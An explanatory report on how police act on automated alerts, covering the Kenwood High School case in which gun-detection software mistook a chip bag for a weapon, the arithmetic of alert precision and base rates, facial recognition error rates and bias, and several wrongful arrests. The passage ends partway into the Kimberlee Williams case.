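# From automated alert to armed response: how police act on machine-generated suspicion

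## What happens between an automated alert and an armed officer's arrival?

Police officers now often act on suspicions that software raised. Programs search camera footage for guns, licence plates and wanted faces, and audio from street microphones for gunfire. When a program finds a possible match, it sends an *alert*, a message that marks a person, object, sound or place as deserving police attention. A *handoff* is any point at which the alert passes from a machine or person to the next person who must act on it. The *reviewer* is whoever checks an alert before it goes further. The *responder* is the officer, usually armed, who stops, searches or arrests someone because of it.

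Public debate about these systems tends to focus on the software's accuracy. Accuracy matters a good deal, but a mistake may take up no more than a few minutes of someone's evening if a reviewer catches it in time. At a Maryland high school in 2025, armed officers came even though reviewers had caught the mistake in time.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, sixteen, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County that evening with friends from the football team, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. The school's security cameras send video to Omnilert's Gun Detect program, which searches it for objects resembling firearms. The county's schools introduced the program in 2023. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, gives a timeline of what followed.

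At 7:04 p.m. the software issued an alert. By 7:06 three people had looked at it: the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a "Safe Schools facilitator" from the county police. They cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, the safety office notifies the police only of alerts it has validated, so this one should not have led to a police response.

Nothing more happened for eleven minutes. At 7:17, the school's principal, who had also received the original alert, reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer who works in the school. Classes had finished hours before, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

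*Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile) repeats the account Allen gave a local television station of the next few minutes. About eight police cars pulled up. Officers pointed a gun at Allen, who wondered "was I about to die?" They made him kneel, handcuffed and searched him, found nothing, and then found a chip bag on the ground where he had been standing. Three friends were there too, and all four later sued. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that their complaint alleges officers handcuffed all of them and made them kneel.

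WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes body camera video that the police released. After taking off the handcuffs, the officers showed Allen the picture from the alert. Several of them looked at it together and concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. The safety staff, working from a desk, had reached much the same conclusion at 7:06.

### What the Inspector General found

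Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the software after several people complained about it, and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal read the alert in a text message, opened the linked video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came in another text. The investigators wrote that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message".

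The principal tried to confirm the alert and, failing to, treated it as live, which was not simply careless. Many people would have done the same with a possible gun at a school. The principal told investigators about watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff, and then speaking to the police, who explained that officers had already cleared the grounds. The principal noticed the cancellation only after that conversation.

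The investigators attributed the alert more to the hand than to the bag. They cited the hand's movement and angle, and an item sticking out slightly past the fingers near the hip. Omnilert's spokesperson had blamed the way light fell on the bag. The two explanations are compatible, since Matthews reports that the Inspector General also listed the object's reflective surface as a cause.

Between November 2023 and November 2025, according to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system required anyone to notify the police. Out of every 1,000 flagged objects, then, about 40 reached the district and fewer than one required notifying the police. The Inspector General did not count *false positives*, which are harmless cases that a system or a reviewer wrongly flags or passes, but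 the students' complaint turns the report's figures into a claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Some of the forwarded alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. An alert for a school officer's own holstered pistol would also be correct, yet it would not require a call to the police. Nor does a call to the police prove that there was a gun.

The relevant measure is the system's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are right, which the 1% figure only roughly indicates. Low precision would not be surprising, because precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines. School cameras film a great many phones, umbrellas and snack bags for every gun, and when the target is that rare, most alerts will be wrong even if the detector is good.

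The Inspector General also found little record of training. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person instruction before the system went live, but the district could not produce attendance logs. There had been a few meetings and no individual training. The report recommended that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app so everyone sees the same format, and that executive staff and police train on the procedure twice a year. The district accepted all three recommendations and had already retrained its administrators.

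Shortening the list of recipients looks like the strongest of these measures, because it doesn't rely on people remembering their training under pressure. A principal who never sees an unreviewed alert cannot pass on a cancelled one, even when tired or frightened. The drawback is that when there is a real gun, the people in the building hear about it a minute or two later.

### "Functioned as intended"

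Nobody in charge of the system thought it had malfunctioned. Omnilert expressed regret and told CNN that "the process functioned as intended", as Tsui and Sottile report. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, similarly defended the program, saying it had signalled an alert so that people could take a look. The police told WMAR-2 News in a statement that their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

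Each of these defences is fairly good on its own. The software is meant to send doubtful objects to people for review, and it did. The district's reviewers got the right answer within about two minutes. The patrol officers had a report of an armed person at a school and no obvious reason to doubt it. But each institution is describing only its own part of the process, and the failure lay in how the parts connected. Baltimore County Public Schools explained that administrators outside the safety office receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". That arrangement, which was part of the design, allowed an alert to leave the school without going through the reviewers. The process sent a picture of a supposed gunman to a principal before anybody at the district had checked it, so it is hard to call the outcome a departure from a sound process. The Inspector General, by Matthews'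 account, also found procedural weaknesses that allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as possible live threats.

The family was not persuaded either. Allen, who had seen the image, told The Baltimore Banner, "It looked like a bag of chips." Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether race had played a part. The Inspector General concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it considers moving objects and not race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because a program with no information about race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, for instance if it has trouble telling a dark object from dark skin. Only a comparison of error rates would show whether this one does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white boys, which no test of the software could answer.

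In November 2026 Allen and the three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. The complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), accuses the schools of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Omnilert's reply, reported in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026), was warmer than its first statement. The company apologised to the students and said that what they went through should not have happened. It still defended the review, and said that everyone who received the alert also received notice of the cancellation. That may well be true, and is consistent with the Inspector General's finding that the principal did not see the notice.

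### The stages of a handoff

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points." Naming the stages of an alert helps to find those points. Most police alerts pass through the same seven stages, although some systems merge or skip a few.

The first is the *sensor*, which at Kenwood was one of the district's cameras. The district counts over 7,000 of them, and the Inspector General counts 9,500. Software turns what the sensor records into a *score*, a number for how strongly the object resembles the target. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, puts the Kenwood alert at a "90% probability" of a gun. That figure means nine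 in ten students with such a score are carrying a gun, as most readers would assume, only if somebody has checked the scores against what turned up. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because so few of the system's forwarded alerts needed the police, although the other alerts may have had lower scores.

The system issues an alert when the score exceeds a *threshold*, which somebody has to choose. Lowering the threshold flags more chip bags, raising it misses more guns, and no setting avoids both errors. In a statement carried by WCBM, Omnilert told reporters that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The company also faces a lawsuit over a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, in which a student killed sixteen-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. According to Matthews, a student injured by the gunman alleges that Omnilert's software was running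 and did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. No court has ruled on that claim.

At the fourth stage, the *reviewer*, Kenwood had two layers. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the picture first and let it through to the district's safety office, where the district's public account of its procedure starts. *Omnilert*, a web page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that the monitoring staff missed an evident error. It also recommends training staff to recognise *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or without checking. The evidence that this bias explains the whole episode is mixed. Omnilert's reviewers may have deferred to a high score, or may have been following a rule to forward anything doubtful, and the district's reviewers looked at the same alert and overruled it.

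The *dispatcher* turns a report into an assignment for officers on patrol. At Kenwood the alert reached this stage outside the official path, through a principal's message and a school officer's call to the precinct. According to the complaint, the message was a screenshot of the original alert, and the school officer forwarded it. A screenshot is a poor way to pass on a warning that may change, because it doesn't update. By 7:17 the alert had been inactive for eleven minutes, and the image didn't show that.

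The *responder* and the *action* come last. The action is what the officer does on arrival, which can range from asking a question to searching someone to firing a shot. A report of a weapon affects how officers approach people and what they are ready to see in those people's hands. The Kenwood officers drew their guns before they had spoken to anyone. One of the three people who cancelled the alert came from the police, as did ten of its fifteen recipients, but the police still sent armed officers. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, complained in WCBM's story that the people involved had many chances to talk to one another and took none of them.

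### Fast and slow routes

Gun detection follows what can be called the fast route, where an alert leads to police action within minutes. So does gunshot detection, which uses microphones instead of cameras. Licence plate readers, which compare passing cars with a list of wanted vehicles, and live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a stored set called a watchlist, also follow this route. Responders know very little when they arrive, and the person they are looking for is in front of them, possibly holding something.

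The slow route takes days or months. A detective runs a still from a shop's camera through facial recognition software, which returns a list of look-alikes from stored photographs. The detective chooses one, perhaps shows the photograph to a witness, and asks a judge for a warrant. Eventually a team of officers goes to make the arrest. They may never have seen the original still, and they may not know that a computer first suggested the name. The stages are the same as at Kenwood, except that the detective is the reviewer and the warrant largely replaces the dispatcher.

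The slow route gives investigators time to look for *corroboration*, meaning evidence against the suspect that does not depend on the alert, such as a fingerprint or a phone's location. It also gives them time to discover that the suspect was in another city. This should make it the safer route, if they use the time. On the fast route, urgency sometimes justifies skipping such checks, as it would have if there had been a gunman at Kenwood. But it justifies less in this case than it seems to, because seventeen minutes passed between the cancellation and the first officer's arrival. The last six, from the principal's report to the patrol car's arrival, were about three times as long as the district's reviewers had needed to see that there was no gun.

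## How likely is it that a flagged person is the right one?

How much checking an alert needs depends on how likely it is to be right. That likelihood depends on both the software's error rate and the base rate. Bayes' rule, which describes how far evidence should change a belief, shows how to combine the two. Facial recognition is a good place to apply the rule because laboratories and London's police publish detailed error counts.

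### Odds and rare targets

The rule is simplest when written in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of 20%.

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. For a live camera, it is the chance that someone on the watchlist triggers an alert, divided by the chance that someone not on the watchlist does.

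Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The system flags 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Before any alert, the odds that a given passer-by is on the list are 5 to 49,995, or about 1 to 10,000. An alert multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000. The odds are then about 0.9 to 1, so the probability that a flagged person is on the list is still only 47%.

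Counting people gives the same answer. On average the system produces 4.5 right alerts and 5 wrong ones, and 4.5 out of 9.5 is 47%. If b is the base rate, h the share of listed people the system catches and w the share of unlisted people it wrongly flags, then

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × w)

If the system wrongly flags 1 person in 1,000 instead, wrong alerts rise from five to fifty and precision falls to about 8%. A vendor could still truthfully say that the system correctly classifies about 99.9% of the people it scans.

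Catching every listed person would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 47% to 50%. Cutting wrong flags to 1 in 100,000 would raise it to 90%. Moving the original camera to a street where fifty listed people pass instead of five would also raise it to 90%, with no change to the software. Precision therefore depends on the place and the watchlist as much as on the product.

The rule also applies to whatever the officer learns next. If new evidence is twenty times more likely for the wanted person than for a stranger, odds of 0.9 to 1 become 18 to 1, or about 95%. This only works if the new evidence is independent of what the officer already has. A second person who looks at the same two photographs adds less than a fingerprint would.

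### Searching a database

On the slow route, the software ranks a *gallery* of stored faces by *similarity score*, the algorithm's measure of how alike two faces are. The highest-scoring faces make up the *candidate list*. The score is not the probability that two faces belong to the same person.

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that two different people score above the threshold, and N the number of stored faces. One stranger's face stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

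1 − (1 − f)^N

A false match rate of one in a million is realistic. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern algorithms can achieve an even lower rate while missing fewer than 1% of true matches, on images typical of government use. A rate of one in a million is very safe for checking one traveller against one passport. But at that rate, searching a gallery of 8 million faces produces eight false candidates on average, with a 99.97% chance of at least one.

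Those eight turn up whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. If the culprit is certainly in it and the software finds them, nine people are above the threshold, and with no other evidence each has a one in nine chance of being the culprit. If there is only an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, each candidate's chance falls to about one in seventeen. If the culprit has never been photographed, every candidate is innocent, and the list may look much the same. The detective usually doesn't know which of these is true.

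A bigger gallery also produces more convincing mistakes. The best false match among a hundred faces may share little more than a hairstyle with the person in the image, while the best among 8 million is roughly the closest look-alike in 8 million people. A striking resemblance is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a huge search than when a detective notices it in someone already suspected for other reasons. Edakoth and colleagues explain that this is why a search needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one check to be equally safe. The few false matches that pass a higher threshold are closer look-alikes, so they are harder for a reviewer to recognize as wrong.

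Independence is the weak point of the formula. The average of eight doesn't depend on it, but the 99.97% does. Real mistakes cluster, so that one search returns thirty look-alikes and another returns none. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the UK's Police National Database, gives several reasons. Most false candidates come from the same demographic group as the person in the search image. The test gallery held about 180,000 photographs of only about 116,000 people, because some had several custody records, so a look-alike with three mugshots had three chances to come up. The volunteers included one pair of identical twins, and the scores between the two were as high as those between two photographs of a single person. (The software never actually chose the wrong twin.)

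### What the laboratories find

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known comparison of facial recognition software. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes investigation, where the threshold is zero and a person reviews the results, from identification, where only scores above a threshold count. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it placed first in every mugshot test in the latest round, from August 2026, including one with a gallery of 12 million identities. It also reports a top-tier result for the fairness of its false positives, and over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

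Rankings don't translate into error rates, but an older result does. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech, 2024) gives figures for NEC, the Japanese company whose software London's police use on the street. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, at a setting where one in 1,000 searches for an absent person returned a false match. The false match rate is per search, so it already accounts for the size of the gallery. Even with only a million faces stored, about one pair in a billion would be wrongly matched. The best software can run at much stricter settings than one in a million and still find nearly everyone, if the photographs are good.

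The National Physical Laboratory tested an older product, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched for them among the 180,000 custody images. It included the volunteer's own mugshot in the gallery for 3,513 searches and left it out for 3,914.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. So with a sharp photograph, it seldom ranks the wrong person above a culprit who is in the gallery. The danger is in searches for a culprit who is not in the gallery, where the threshold makes a very large difference.

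| Threshold | Right person returned, if in gallery | False match, if absent: everyone | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

If half the culprits are in the gallery, 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.70 return the right person 499 times and only innocent people 163 times, so about a quarter of the searches that return anyone are misleading. If only a tenth of the culprits are in the gallery, about three quarters are misleading. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would reduce that share to under 2%, but the searches would miss two or three of every hundred culprits who are in the gallery.

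These numbers seem to favour the stricter setting. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for the national database after learning of the test results in September 2024. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

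The forces lost three quarters of the results, far more than one would expect for true matches from the laboratory's table. One explanation is that most of the lost leads were false, and the forces were better off without them. Another is that real search images are poor. The laboratory's volunteers looked reasonably straight at good cameras, and about 200 pixels separated their eyes in the finished pictures. A still from a shop's ceiling camera may be blurred, dark and taken from above, so the culprit's own mugshot may score no higher than a stranger's. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting accordingly. Both explanations are probably partly true, and only a follow-up of the lost leads would show how many pointed to the right person.

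The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but published figures narrow it down. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the database test gives a success rate of over 99% at "the operational setting used by police", when the right person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches begin to rise steeply. Police search the real database about 25,000 times a month. It holds some 19 million images, about a hundred times as many as the test gallery, so multiplication turns a 2.7% false match rate in the test into roughly three false candidates per search. Clustering and a different mix of faces make that a crude estimate, but the laboratory's percentages are probably too low for the real gallery at the same threshold, at least for images as clear as the volunteers'.

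The Home Office says a trained operator and then an investigator must look at every match, and officers must seek corroboration before acting. Such safeguards did not prevent the wrongful arrest that Gould, a solicitor, describes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

### Who gets wrongly matched

At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches with photographs of Black women produced false matches, compared with 0.1% for white women. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the differences, because the rate for Black men was 0.4%, lower than for Asian women (3.0%) and Asian men (5.3%). The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

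A false match harms someone in the gallery, usually of the same demographic group as the person in the search image, by making them a possible suspect. Who gets harmed therefore depends partly on whom the police are looking for, and the laboratory found that this can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. It reweighted its results to match arrests in England and Wales. White men made up about 69% of those arrests but only 29% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of false candidates, and Black women 1% and 9%. White men were still the largest group of wrongly suggested people, but Asian men and Black women were wrongly suggested far more often relative to their share of the searches.

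Cognitec told Biometric Update that newer versions of its product have reduced the bias considerably (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). That is plausible, but it doesn't help people in a database that uses the old version. The Home Office has bought a replacement from IDEMIA, and its *Summary* (2025) of that product's test reports settings with high accuracy and no significant difference between groups. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, within a range of thresholds the software found everyone who was in the gallery and made no false matches for any group.

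That is a much better result than Cognitec's. But a system that makes no mistakes in about 3,900 independent searches could still have a true error rate as high as 1 in 1,300, which would produce up to about twenty false matches in a month of 25,000 searches. Testing a few hundred volunteers photographed many times gives even less assurance. The comparison between groups has the same limit, because finding no errors in any group doesn't show that their true error rates are equal.

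### London's record, per face and per alert

In 2020 the Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus. The software raised eight alerts, and one was right, according to The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. The seven errors amount to 0.08% of the faces scanned but 87.5% of the alerts. The second rate is the one that matters to an officer about to stop somebody, because it measures how often a flagged person was the wrong one.

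The record has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report on live facial recognition covers September 2024 to September 2025. For that year, POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true, and 962 arrests. Adding up the January to mid-October entries in the force's list of deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives approximate totals for a second period.

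| | Sept 2024 – Sept 2025 | 6 Jan – 16 Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | about 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | about 2,880 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
| False alerts per face | about 1 in 300,000 | about 1 in 270,000 |
| False alerts per alert | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 170 |

Precision is above 99% in both periods. The 2026 list marks about fifty more alerts as true but "unconfirmed", and even if all of them were wrong, precision would still be close to 98%. London does better than the worked example of 50,000 passers-by because wrong flags are about thirty times rarer and wanted faces are more common, with about one passer-by in 1,500 setting off a correct alert. The watchlists are large, with about 15,000 to 19,000 faces in 2026.

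This record is better than laboratory testing suggested. According to Computer Weekly, the National Physical Laboratory estimated in 2023 that NEC's live system, at a threshold of 0.6, would falsely match 1 person in 6,000 when using a watchlist of 10,000. At that rate, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts instead of ten. Unnoticed errors can hardly explain the gap, because the police would have had to miss errors in a quarter of all alerts. It seems more likely that the software is newer or that the 2023 estimate was very rough. The force has also raised its threshold for a match, at least on paper. POST gives 0.6 for 2024–25, and every deployment in 2026 used 0.64.

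The police often quote false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports a rate of 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police. It adds that officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. In a later statement from the force, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley said there were 12 false alerts from over three million faces "last year".

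Critics also divide by the number of faces scanned, but they count arrests. A page published by the Greater London Authority reports 804 arrests from nearly two million faces scanned since 2020, "an arrest rate of just 0.04%". The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that the cameras treat millions of innocent people as suspects, and that most of the people flagged weren't wanted for arrest. The arithmetic behind the second objection is right, since 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts is 46%.

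However, an alert can be correct without leading to an arrest. The watchlists include people such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions, and an officer may stop one, find that they are complying and let them go. In Uxbridge on 27 April 2026, 14 confirmed true alerts led to two arrests and eleven other outcomes. So the police are right that the software rarely picks the wrong face. The critics' figures help in judging whether scanning several thousand people for each arrest is worth the intrusion, a separate question that more accurate software would not settle.

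Two other London trials show that a low error rate can mean little by itself. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned over 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000, and got one false match and no arrests. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that about 470,000 people passed fixed cameras in Croydon and the police made 173 arrests. The rail trial had fewer false alerts per face than the Metropolitan Police normally has, but either very few wanted people walked past or the watchlist was wrong for the people who did.

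Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The police told the BBC that the number was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant". Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, which is borderline. If 40% were, the probability falls to about 1%, and if 30% were, to less than 0.2%. South East Londoner found that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards where the Black population was above the London average, which raises the expected share, though probably not to half.

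The force has long relied on the 2023 laboratory test, which found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false matches rose and a significant racial imbalance appeared at 0.58 and 0.56. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the force's facial recognition, told The Guardian that the sample was far too small to support the police's claims. His objection is sound, for the same reason that zero errors can't show that error rates are equal.

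The software may not be the only cause. Big Brother Watch's investigations lead told South East Londoner that the watchlist itself is "disproportionately targeted towards ethnic minorities". If so, the software compares a Black passer-by with more faces from their own group, and so with more potential look-alikes, than it does a white passer-by. Even if it were equally likely to mismatch two people from the same group, whichever group that was, it would then wrongly flag Black people more often. The force could check this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists next to that of the crowds it scans.

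## How have facial recognition matches led to wrongful arrests?

Most of the known wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches came from the slow process of searching stored photographs. Robert Williams's was the first to become widely known. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about thirty hours. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan, had gone through hundreds of photographs that the software returned for a surveillance image and mistakenly picked his. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes Coulson as later testifying, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern". Police in Detroit and in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had made similar mistakes in 2019, but those arrests came to light only after Williams's.

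### From a still to a warrant

The case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, shows the usual path in detail. Dillon is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach and several officers, and his lawyers give his side of the story in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). (The ACLU is the American Civil Liberties Union.)

In November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the restaurant's video of him on a computer screen. The picture was blurry, and the man's face was in shadow and turned partly away. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the man to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search. O'Connell's notes describe the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure was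 a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The complaint alleges that the sergeant didn't mention the number of other candidates or their scores. If the search used FACES, Florida's shared police system, it covered tens of millions of images, enough to include a close look-alike for almost anyone.

O'Connell then compared the images himself. He phoned Dillon the same day, said he was looking at the mugshot and the video, and told him, "I'm convinced it was you." Dillon answered that he lived more than 300 miles away, had never visited the town, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell left this call out of the case file.

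Another officer then showed a lineup of six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy that night but knew the man as a regular customer. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. Her answer should have worried the police, because Dillon lived 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's. A check of licence plate readers also found no sign of his two vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.

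Six months later, the warrant application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice but omitted the distance, the regular customer, the licence plate results and Dillon's denial. A judge signed it the next day, and a deputy from Dillon's county arrested him at home. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The man in the video had apparently ordered his food online or by app, so payment records might have identified him, but the complaint alleges that nobody asked for them.

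### Why a lineup adds so little

A lineup places the suspect's photograph among *fillers*, pictures of people the police know are innocent. If the witness is guessing, an innocent suspect in a lineup of six should be chosen no more often than any filler. This protection works reasonably well when the police suspected the person for some reason other than appearance, such as a fingerprint or a stolen phone.

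After a facial recognition search, the suspect is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit. The police fill the rest of the lineup with people who resemble the suspect, and these people will usually look less like the culprit than he does. So a witness with a good memory may well pick the suspect even if he is innocent. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post.

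As a hypothetical example, suppose a witness picks the culprit from a six-person lineup 60% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, suppose the witness still picks someone 60% of the time, but is equally likely to pick any of the six. The innocent suspect is then picked 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pick is 60 divided by 10, or 6. But if the innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2.

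The earlier search returned the culprit and eight innocent people, so each candidate had about an 11% chance of being the culprit. If a witness picks a candidate from an ordinary lineup, that chance rises to 43%. A pick from the lineup with the look-alike raises it only to 13%, although the witness may be just as certain and the report will read the same.

Police can make a mistaken match worse by steering the witness, as they did with Christopher Gatlin. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. A detective searched local mugshots with a picture of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, and chose Gatlin from the results. Feldman had a brain injury and had told the police he remembered almost nothing. During the lineup, he put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then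 encouraged him to imagine the men in both photographs wearing stocking caps, and Feldman switched to Gatlin.

That was the only evidence when the police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent sixteen months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge eventually watched the body camera recording and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case.

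Stricter lineup rules would have helped Gatlin, but a witness can still pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit, even if the officer in the room doesn't know who the suspect is. Police might reduce this risk by running the same still against photographs of people who were in prison on the day of the crime, and using the closest matches as fillers. An innocent look-alike would then stand out less, but witnesses would also find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect.

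### Angela Lipps and the photograph on the card

In the spring of 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were working on a similar case. A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) reports that they put the photograph from the suspect's card into Clearview AI, a face search service with billions of pictures, many taken from the internet. The search led them to a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

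A fake card can carry anyone's photograph, so even a perfect search could only have established whose face was on it, not who stood at the counter. West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the lead with Fargo's police, who had asked for it. One phone call would have corrected Fargo's detectives, who "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures, as their chief, Dave Zibolski, put it in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

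A Fargo detective then wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Her lawsuit disputes this, claiming that she and the woman on video differed in build, features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges the detective, Lucas Heck, failed to disclose that the match came from the fake card. If so, the people who approved the charges and the warrant had little chance of spotting the problem.

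US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025, while she was looking after four young children. The Fargo police had not contacted her first. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, where alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter also had to be settled. She then spent nearly two months in jail in North Dakota, unable to pay a $100,000 bond. Her lawyer there asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the fraud was going on in Fargo, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. She got out on Christmas Eve, having lost her home, car and dog.

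Fargo's police could have sought the bank records, the obvious check, before asking for a warrant. Eric Rice, one of Lipps's lawyers, told A&E that they should also have shown witnesses a lineup. That might have cleared her if the physical differences were as plain as the lawsuit claims. But someone using a fake ID has good reason to choose a photograph that looks like them, so a bank teller could have picked Lipps too, whereas a record of a purchase in another state doesn't depend on resemblance.

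Zibolski first defended the department by saying "the system isn't perfect". In March 2026 he acknowledged errors and barred his officers from relying on other departments' facial recognition. The Fargo Police Department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, now directs officers to submit all the images from an incident. That addresses the mix-up over the card, but an officer could still mistake a good match for proof. The city denies Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Prosecutors can charge her again if they find more evidence.

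### Three police departments and one anonymous search

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone in Maryland impersonated bank customers and withdrew thousands of dollars from branches in three counties. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, which has taken up her case, describe how the police got her name.

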